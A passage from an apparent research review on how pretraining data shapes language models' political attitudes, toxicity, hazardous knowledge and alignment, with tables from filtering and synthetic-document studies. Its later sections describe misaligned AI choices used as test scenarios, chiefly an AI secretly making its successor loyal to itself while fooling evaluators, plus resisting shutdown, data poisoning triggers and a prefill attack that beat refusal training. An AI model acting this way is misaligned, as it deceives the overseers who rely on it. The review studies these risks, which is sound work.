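A larger problem is that the study codes support for four of the policies as left-wing and support for the other four as right-wing. The RefinedWeb counts show the effect of this coding.

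| Policy | Support counts as | Supporting documents | Opposing documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Left | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | Left | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Social welfare | Left | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | Right | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
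| Restrictive financial policy | Right | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy | Right | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

A hypothetical model that leaned left equally on every policy, scoring 0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the last four, would have a correlation of 0.91 with the last column, even though it had learned nothing about which policies RefinedWeb's writers feel strongly about. Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, has a correlation of 0.88. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the corpora and the models share a general left lean, but weak evidence that a model follows its corpus issue by issue. Ceron and colleagues do point out, however, that most of the models are least decided on law and order, where most of the datasets also have only a weak stance.

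The corpora are also too similar for the correlations to show which text a model learned from. The pretraining and midtraining datasets correlate at 0.96 on average. Since Olmo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3 at 0.953 with the Pile, Olmo 3 must mathematically correlate at 0.76 or more with the Pile, which is not part of its training data. The post-training data leans the same way as the pretraining data, so the correlations can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of SFT. The comparison is even less informative for preference data, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses, not from their average leaning.

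Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't establish cause. The sample also has no corpus that leans right. If a model trained on one gave right-leaning answers, the case that attitudes follow their frequency in the corpus would be much stronger.

### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S., et al., 2025) used more specific questions. Political scientists had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each of 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each. They then searched five corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the researchers' own ratings of 80 documents.

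Only two of the models, both versions of the first OLMo 7B, had certainly been trained on the corpus they were compared with, an earlier version of Dolma. Their answers correlated with that corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither model significantly matched the surveyed public, Democrats, Republicans or the justices, and a formal test confirmed that the match with the corpus was stronger. This is stronger evidence than the result from eight issues because it uses four times as many questions and includes a comparison with people. Even so, a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation between cases.

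Some of the other models complicate the picture:

- Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an open approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents. The difference could easily be chance.
- T0, an older model, matched the general public and none of the corpora.
- BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora listed for it. Xu and colleagues suspect that its text in other languages is responsible.

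All the models except T0 and BLOOMZ also matched the web corpora Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, whether or not they had trained on them. These models included GPT-4o and Gemma, whose developers haven't disclosed their training data. A model's answers therefore resemble web text in general, and the study's results don't link them to a particular corpus.

The gap between models and surveyed people also has an explanation that doesn't involve training. People who write publicly about a court case are not a random sample of the public. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* similarly argues that models trained on old documents reflect the archive that survived, not the population of the time. What survived depended on who could write and what libraries kept.

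### Changing the text

Experiments can test what happens when the text changes, which correlations can't. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news articles and Reddit posts from the American left, centre and right. Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models' scores on the Political Compass Test in the same direction. Most of the shifts were small, and because neither model was an assistant, the experiment didn't show whether the effect survives post-training.

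*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules"* (2025) varied the date of the text instead of its politics, fine-tuning models on 593 novels grouped by decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. When the models were prompted to write about people in various roles, the share of women among leaders rose from 8% for the 1950s to 22% for the 2010s. This bias changed with the date of the books, though it is a bias in what the models depict and not a stated opinion.

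The most informative experiment of this kind concerns the Chinese press. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print as ordinary articles. In *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained scripted articles, the second contained other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first by topic and date, and the third was a random sample of Chinese web pages. Every version then received standard post-training in English.

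The researchers then asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared the answers with those of the original model, which had no additional pretraining. All three sets made the answers more favourable to the government, and the scripted articles did so most. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 random web pages answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called the country a democracy.

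The way the text was written evidently matters. The three sets were the same size, so the number of documents can't explain the differences between them. The matched articles covered the same events as the scripted ones, so subject matter can't explain the scripts' advantage. Waight and colleagues suggest that models pick up scripted material easily because its phrasing is consistent.

This is also one of the few experiments in which an attitude from next-token training persisted through post-training. The post-training used standard English-language data, so it probably contained little about Chinese politics. The result therefore fits the expectation that later training doesn't change attitudes on topics it doesn't cover. The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in an ordinary corpus, because the model was trained on them at the end of pretraining. The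 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were.

### Share and number

At about 1,000 tokens each, those 6,400 articles would total 6.4 million tokens, while Llama 2 originally trained on about 2 trillion. If only the share of the whole corpus mattered, so little text should have had no visible effect, even at the end of training.

Part of the answer is that a model predicts text in context. Let n(a, c) be the number of documents that express attitude a in context c, such as Chinese text about the country's leaders. A model that has learned to recognise the context, and has no other information, minimises its loss by predicting

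$$p(a\mid c)=\frac{n(a,c)}{\sum_b n(b,c)}$$

where the sum runs over all the attitudes that appear in that context. Suppose 900 documents about a policy support it and 100 oppose it. Adding a million recipes to the corpus reduces the policy's share of the corpus but leaves the prediction at 90%. Adding 800 opposing documents about the same policy brings it down to 50%.

In Chinese web text, propaganda makes up a much larger share of documents on some political topics than of documents overall. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web text, for documents that share long passages with scripted articles or with articles from an official propaganda app. They found 3.1 million, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The proportion ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mention particular leaders or political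 institutions, but was close to the overall rate for football and the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web.

The formula also helps explain a finding from research on data poisoning, where someone plants documents that teach a model to react to a rare trigger phrase. A roughly constant number of planted documents can be enough even as the rest of the corpus grows. This is still consistent with share mattering, because no other document contains the trigger, so the planted ones make up all the text in their context however large the corpus is. There only need to be enough of them for the model to learn the pattern. For the same reason, diluting such data with clean text is unreliable unless the clean text covers the same situations.

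Most political and moral attitudes differ from trigger phrases because many documents discuss the same subjects and disagree. An attitude's share of the documents in a context should therefore matter more than the absolute number of documents that express it. But training in one context can also affect answers in others. Training on the Chinese scripts changed Llama 2's answers in other languages too, most of all in Japanese and in Chinese written with traditional characters, which share many tokens with the simplified characters of the scripts. The formula is best read as an approximate description of what influences a model's predictions.

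### Models trained only on old text

A more radical test is to replace the whole corpus. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on 260 billion tokens of English text from before about 1930. If attitudes follow the corpus, the model should have the attitudes of that period.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) measured this as part of a study of how people perceive the past. They turned old opinion-poll questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household. Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed 12 of these sentences with a judgment and a reason, at least 25 times per sentence. The two models' usual judgments were opposite on ten of the 12. Talkie's completions described the death penalty for murder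 and the spanking of children as justifiable, and predicted that marriages between people of different races would fail.

Several things besides the corpus could have contributed to this contrast. GPT-5.5 is a much more capable model with extensive post-training. It declined to take a side in about a third of the initial trials, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts. They also chose the 12 subjects for being morally contested, so ten out of 12 is not an estimate of the rate for moral questions in general.

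For eight of the sentences, Yakura and colleagues could compare talkie's verdict with the earliest Gallup poll on the subject, and talkie matched the majority on five. Random guessing would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The polls also date from 1936 or later, so the people surveyed had lived through events too recent for talkie's corpus. The result neither confirms nor rules out that talkie's verdicts reflect opinion in its period, and talkie's corpus contains only what people of that period published.

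A cleaner test would give the same sentences to talkie and to its twin, which Levine and colleagues also released. The twin has the same architecture and the same amount of training but was trained on modern web text, so the comparison would hold almost everything but the corpus constant. Yakura and colleagues recommend this comparison but did not run it.

A smaller project suggests why an old corpus doesn't produce one fixed attitude. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period newspaper phrase about "the Jewish question", one model continued with an antisemitic stereotype. Given a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, a larger model wrote a birth notice with no ethnic subject. These are single samples, but they are what one would expect if the prejudice is tied to certain contexts and appears when the prompt resembles them.

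### One model in many languages

Comparing a model's answers in different languages provides a natural experiment, because the training text differs between languages but the weights are the same.

Waight and colleagues used this to look for the influence of state media on commercial models whose training data is secret. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine human judges could compare them without knowing which was which. The judges found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, so the answers in Chinese were not more positive in general. When a language model judged the answers, the pattern was stronger in GPT-4o and Claude Opus than in the smaller GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet.

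The researchers then examined 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a language. Models tended to describe a country's government more favourably in the national language than in English where the press is less free, but the difference was close to zero or slightly negative where the press is freest. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive on its own. But the cross-country pattern is consistent with the Llama 2 experiment, in which only the training text changed.

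*Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, July 2026) examined differences in general values instead of political ones. It analysed 309,815 conversations on subjective matters, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked which of 339 values each response expressed, and a statistical procedure reduced these to four axes, such as warmth against rigour. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan may therefore end up thinking better of it than someone who asks in Russian.

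Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users themselves expressed, so the differences don't merely reflect what people in each language ask about. However, the four axes capture only 15% of the remaining variation. The news site The Decoder notes that Anthropic could not fully rule out bias in how the labelling model treats different languages.

Anthropic says it doesn't yet know which properties of the training data produce the differences. The writing in some languages may come from different kinds of sources, such as more professional documents, which would make the corpus responsible. Training Claude towards consistent values may also work less well in languages with little data, which would be a limit of post-training. Or Claude could be following the conversational norms of each language, as the persona view would predict. All three would produce some variation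 by language, so the study establishes that values vary but doesn't favour one explanation. It also concerns manner, such as how warmly Claude responds to a business plan, more than positions on issues such as immigration.

### Preferences that no text seems to state

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported some strong preferences with no visible source in the corpus, which we would not expect if attitudes followed their frequency there. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a numerical utility to each outcome. Larger models' choices were more coherent, and more capable models' utilities were more alike. The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued lives in Nigeria even more highly.

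Hardly anyone writes that one nationality's lives are worth ten times another's, and many documents say that all lives have equal worth. The amount of news coverage doesn't explain the ranking either, since English-language news covers American deaths far more than Nigerian ones. If the ranking is real, it must come from something less direct. Writing about aid and injustice might lead a model to associate concern with poorer countries, though Japan, a rich country, doesn't fit that explanation well. Post-training that rewards sensitivity towards some groups could have a similar side effect.

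It may not be a stable preference at all, since it disappeared when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option. The method also magnifies small differences. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives in country X follows a logarithmic curve:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

If two countries have the same slope a, the number of lives in one that balances a single life in the other is

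$$\exp\!\left(\frac{b_1-b_2}{a}\right)$$

so the exchange rate grows exponentially with the gap between the fitted constants. A gap of 2.3a becomes ten to one, and a gap of 4.6a becomes a hundred to one. A slight but consistent tendency to pick one country when forced can therefore appear as an extreme valuation.

The broader finding that capable models come to resemble one another is harder to attribute to the format. Overlapping web text could cause it, as could similar post-training or training on other models' answers. To tell these apart, someone would have to repeat the measurements on models that differ only in their corpus, with a neutral answer available.

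## What changes when text is removed before training

Filtering allows a comparison between models that differ mainly in their corpus. Researchers remove documents of one kind, pretrain a model on the rest, and compare it with a model pretrained on everything. If attitudes follow their frequency in context, the size of the effect is predictable. Suppose that a share p of the documents on a subject express some attitude, and that the filter removes a share r of these documents and a share f of the others. The new share p′ then satisfies

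$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

If 20% of the documents express an attitude, and a filter removes 90% of those and 10% of the rest, about 2.7% of the remaining documents express it. A model that simply reflects its corpus should then express the attitude about 2.7% of the time.

### How filters choose text

The simplest filter is a list of words. The original version of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, left out every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Such a filter takes little compute but doesn't account for context, so it can delete a medical page along with a pornographic one.

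A trained classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) scored toxicity (profane, explicit, insulting or threatening text) with the Perspective API, which was trained on people's ratings of online comments. Perspective sometimes flags neutral text, and its scores reflect the raters' norms. Newer filters rely on language models. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rate web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained a small model on the ratings. They then scored the corpus with both this model and a larger language model, and kept the higher score so that they would miss less harmful text.

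Quality filters use a classifier trained to recognise text that resembles a reference collection, such as Wikipedia and books, and the developer drops text that doesn't. Longpre and colleagues found that these filters made models' output more toxic. One reason may be that books score well on quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than other sources. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also made the output more toxic.

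Any filter for rare material also deletes a lot of harmless text. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter removes 950 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones. If a model trained on the remaining text behaves differently, the loss of the harmless documents could be the cause.

### What a fair comparison requires

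Filtering shrinks the corpus, so a filtered model may differ only because it was trained on less text. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried left 61% of C4, and question-answering performance fell by 2.7% on average. They acknowledge that the smaller corpus could explain the drop.

Training both models on the same number of tokens removes part of this problem. Replacing the filtered documents with others on similar subjects removes more of it, since a filter for dangerous biology may otherwise leave little biology of any kind. Another control is to delete an equal amount of harmless text instead. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of very small models, did this with a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the models' social biases and slightly hurt their performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic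 sentences hurt performance equally but didn't reduce bias as much, so the toxic text must have contributed to the bias.

Researchers should also train the two models on their shared documents in the same order. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that when safety material entered training changed how often the finished models complied with harmful requests. Finally, researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds, which set the starting weights, to see how much two models differ by chance.

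Few published experiments do all of this. Stella Biderman of the nonprofit EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the cost and time of pretraining make such work rare in public research, while companies that could afford it are secretive about their pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that these experiments are error-prone and slow to give feedback. Developers' own accounts of what they remove tend to be brief. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

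### Removing knowledge

The best evidence that filtering works concerns facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of those terms. Their strict filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A milder version filtered pretraining the same way, but in midtraining it removed only the flagged documents that a classifier rejected, or 4.96% of midtraining documents. The researchers replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

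Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where chance is 25%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

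The effect of the removal also persisted through further training. The researchers trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted acquiring the knowledge. This resistance lasted more than ten times as long as in models whose knowledge had been suppressed by post-training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text brought back the suppressed knowledge but had no such effect on the filtered models. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it.

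Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous science from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since chance is 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

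They also found that a classifier's test results can be misleading. Of their six methods, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at telling harmful from harmless documents in a synthetic test. But when they used it as a second check on real data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model needed only a seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model. When whole documents were filtered instead, it needed about a thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, so filtering knowledge may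 work better, relative to no filtering, as models grow.

A model can still work out some of what a filter removes. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The filter kept statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" but removed those that went from the effect to the drug, which a poisoner could use to choose a drug. After refusal training, small models pretrained on this data refused direct requests for poisons. But an attack that supplied the first word of the answer succeeded 30.6% of the time, which means the models had learned to reverse the facts. Removing every mention of a harmful effect nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Attitudes may be even harder to remove, since a model could piece them together from many kinds of text.

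### Why a disposition is different

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works on precise facts because few documents contain them. A model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, and it can learn either behavior from nearly any large corpus.

Rathi and Radford's results suggest a further reason. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The models trained without medical words refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. The researchers think these models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model can't use this shortcut for toxicity, because most of the words in an insult also occur in harmless sentences. It needs examples to learn what makes the combination insulting.

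### Toxicity filtering

Longpre and colleagues observed this trade-off in 2023, when they pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. Removing more toxic text made the models' output less toxic, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity, even after they were trained on that task. The models that recognised it best were pretrained on a corpus with the *least* toxic documents removed. Removing particular sources had a similar effect. Removing books, which make up about 7% of the Pile, reduced toxic output by about 6% and recognition by about 1%.

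In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how toxic pretraining data affects a model after later steps to reduce its toxicity. They pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on C4 with added text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models with different seeds at each step. They then applied several methods of reducing toxicity. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts about minorities and other groups.

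| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

As the frequency account predicts, the first row shows that the base model with more toxic text in its corpus is more toxic. After every treatment, that model is the less toxic of the two, by a small margin with SFT and a large one with DPO and steering. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, but stayed below that of the clean model. With DPO, the best proportion was 10% or 15%, depending on the test.

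Strong steering made the model trained on 4chan much worse at predicting ordinary text, so its score of 2.6 makes it look better than it is. Weak steering is a fairer comparison. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and steering harmed its predictions much less.

#### The proposed explanation

Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the result to cleaner internal representations. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The researchers call the largest overlap between a concept i and any other concept its entanglement:

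$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each v is a direction of length 1. If steering moves the model's activity by an amount α against the toxicity direction, it also moves the activity along some other concept's direction by αE. When the entanglement E is 0.9, the shift along an unrelated direction, such as grammar or a topic, is nearly as large as the shift against toxicity. When E is 0.3, it is less than a third as large, so the researchers can steer harder before the model's writing suffers.

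In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became much less entangled with other concepts as its share of the data grew. The evidence from OLMo is less direct. Li, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of different parts of the network. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. Toxicity was therefore easier to detect, but this doesn't quite show that it was less entangled with other concepts.

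The results could also have other explanations. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the models with more 4chan text trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. Besides being more toxic than C4, 4chan consists of short, informal replies. Adding the same amount of polite forum conversation instead would have shown whether the toxicity mattered.

### Results since then

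The closest thing to a replication, by Sam and colleagues, supports the finding. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. With ordinary text generation, the base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe. But the other models had trained on harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and on examples of refusals. This extra teaching, rather than greater knowledge of harm, may have made them safer. Maini and colleagues favour such rewriting over removal because it keeps the information and adds a judgment. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from that project and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones.

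Other studies found that reducing toxicity in training makes a model's output less toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reduced the influence of toxic words during training and cut toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models, and up to three times compared with methods such as DPO. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrote toxic passages in the training text, which lowered the probability of toxic output from GPT-2 XL, an older model, from 0.42 to 0.18. Neither result contradicts the first row of the table, but *IF-GUIDE* challenges the idea that developers need toxic text to reach low toxicity, because its models were less toxic than those treated with DPO.

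The most careful test of how the amount of unsafe data affects a model comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on image collections with different shares of unsafe images. With no unsafe images in the collection, 16.6% of the model's output was unsafe. That figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the collection was unsafe, 25.5% at 5%, and 26.4% at 9.6%. A second seed gave nearly the same results. Placing the same 96,000 unsafe images in a collection of one million instead of eight million raised unsafe output from 20.6% to 26.2%, so their share mattered more than their number.

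Even here, output was far from proportional to the data. A model trained on no unsafe images still produced some, presumably by combining harmless elements. Raising the unsafe share of the training data eightfold from 1.2% added less than six points to the rate of unsafe output. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point increase from the first addition of unsafe images. The effect appeared only with prompts designed to provoke unsafe images. With ordinary prompts, every model's rate of unsafe output was about 1%.

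### What this means for the three views

These results count against the idea that frequency alone sets a model's values. They also fit poorly with the KL formula, which implies that if two base models are trained with the same reward, the more toxic one should stay more toxic. In the experiment with 4chan text, DPO lowered toxicity by 22 points in the model trained on that text and by less than three points in the clean model, so the model trained on 4chan text ended up less toxic. Pretraining therefore affects how far later training can move a model, as well as where the model starts.

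This fits the view that pretraining supplies raw material, as long as that material includes bad examples. But the choice of corpus still matters, because the same preference training produced quite different models from two corpora. A developer can't choose the text carelessly and expect post-training to correct it.

On the persona view, a decent character has to recognise abuse to avoid it, and a model learns to recognise it partly from text in which people object to it. A filter that removes whole conversations removes the objections too. If this is right, abuse followed by criticism should help later training more than abuse alone. The experiments with 4chan text didn't test the two separately, but Sam and colleagues' study found a benefit from rewritten text, which is consistent with the idea.

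None of these experiments removed a political or moral position. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could misuse alignment methods, argues that classifiers based on language models can remove viewpoints as well as facts. The toxicity results suggest that such a filter might leave a model bad at recognising the missing view without making it reliably hold the opposite one. The filter could also delete much of what minorities have written.

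Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers. Going by the results on biology, this might remove the detailed know-how more reliably than the willingness to use it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of misaligned AI improved behaviour less than adding documents about well-behaved AI.

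## What changes when text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI is added

Web text includes science fiction about machines that turn on their makers, news reports of misbehaving chatbots, and technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner suggested that such text could help produce the behaviour it predicts, and called this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers don't want, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

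The proposed mechanism has two steps. First, a model can learn a statement from one kind of document and act on it in a different setting, as the model trained on statements about Pangolin did when it answered in German. Second, developers tell the model that it is an AI assistant. If the corpus mostly describes AI systems as seeking power, the model may predict that the character it is playing seeks power too. The alignment prior is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when told to act as a given persona. If Turner is right, more text about dangerous AI should shift this prior towards misalignment, and more text about trustworthy AI should shift it the other way.

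### Pretraining with different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes the first controlled test. Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the test. The main comparison has four models:

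- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary text.
- The filtered model trained on the same text without anything that matched a list of terms connected with AI. The list caught 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the researchers filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
- A third model trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1% of its tokens.
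- A fourth trained on the ordinary text plus the same amount about AI systems behaving well.

Upsampling means adding documents of a chosen kind. The filter was crude and caught "OpenAI" and "transformer" as well as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet", so it also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI.

The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model has to design its successor and has found techniques that could give the successor either the developers' goals or the model's own. The aligned option is to give the successor the developers' goals, even though the model's own preferences may not survive. The misaligned option is to make the successor loyal to the model's values while evaluators believe that it follows the official specification.

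Claude Opus 4.5 based 2,671 of the scenarios on blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook. For each scenario in the first group, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses well and about 2,800 in which it chooses badly. These included research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The models wrote no documents for the textbook scenarios, so those scenarios show whether the effect carries over to new questions.

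Four more models had the same pretraining as the unfiltered model but were trained on the synthetic documents late in training. Two trained on 500 million tokens of these documents during midtraining. For the other two, the same amount made up half of an extra billion tokens of training at the very end. All the models then went through the same SFT and preference optimisation, closely based on Olmo 3's.

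The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-trained models had a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that called them helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, matching questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matching | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
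| Bad behaviour, throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Bad behaviour, at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Good behaviour, at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Adding documents about good behaviour helped by far the most. It lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the matching questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out ones, so the model had not just memorised answers to particular scenarios. After identical post-training, its rate of misaligned choices was still 25 points lower than the unfiltered model's. Filtering helped less, but it tests Turner's hypothesis most directly because it is the only comparison that measures the effect of text already on the web. Combining the two lowered misaligned choices after post-training only slightly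 further, from 9% to 7%.

Adding good documents only at the end of pretraining brought the base model's rate down to about 1%, with less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout. After post-training, the rate on matching questions was 9% with either timing. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

General ability fell somewhat. The average score on seven standard tests dropped from 49% to 45% for the model with good documents throughout, and to 47% for the two with late additions. Most of the larger drop came from a test of common-sense physics and a test of school science, where scores fell by 11 points each. Training one model from scratch cost about $35,000, and the researchers trained each version only once, so they can't say how much of the decline is due to chance.

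### Where the pattern breaks down

Good and bad documents should have had effects of similar strength if the model simply reproduced the frequency of each behaviour. Suppose the ordinary corpus contains N documents that bear on these choices, and the AI behaves badly in 45% of them. To bring that share down to 9%, the good documents must number 4N:

$$\frac{0.45N}{N+4N}=0.09$$

The same number of bad documents would then raise it to

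$$\frac{0.45N+4N}{N+4N}=0.89$$

The model that trained on bad documents throughout reached only 51%, and on held-out questions it was no worse than the unfiltered model. Its rate of misaligned choices dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of bad documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error that would explain the drop. Midtraining also introduced the multiple-choice material, so the drop may partly reflect the model learning the test's format.

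However, documents about badly behaved AI can have a broad effect. The models given these documents late in training chose the misaligned option on 60% and 68% of the held-out questions. The effect did not carry over to those questions when the documents were spread thinly throughout training.

Post-training then reversed the order. The model with bad documents throughout fell from 51% to 21%, below both the unfiltered and the filtered model. The researchers compare this with the finding that toxic text in the corpus can make toxicity easier to remove later. That may be right, but exposure to bad behaviour can't be enough, because the two models given bad documents late remained at 42% and 43%. Perhaps early exposure teaches a model to recognise misconduct, while late exposure changes what it does by default. However, the model with bad documents throughout also trained on about eleven times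 as many of them as the late models, and each version was trained only once, so the reversal could be due to chance.

The good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. The researchers fine-tuned their four main models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After the financial fine-tuning, the model trained on good documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

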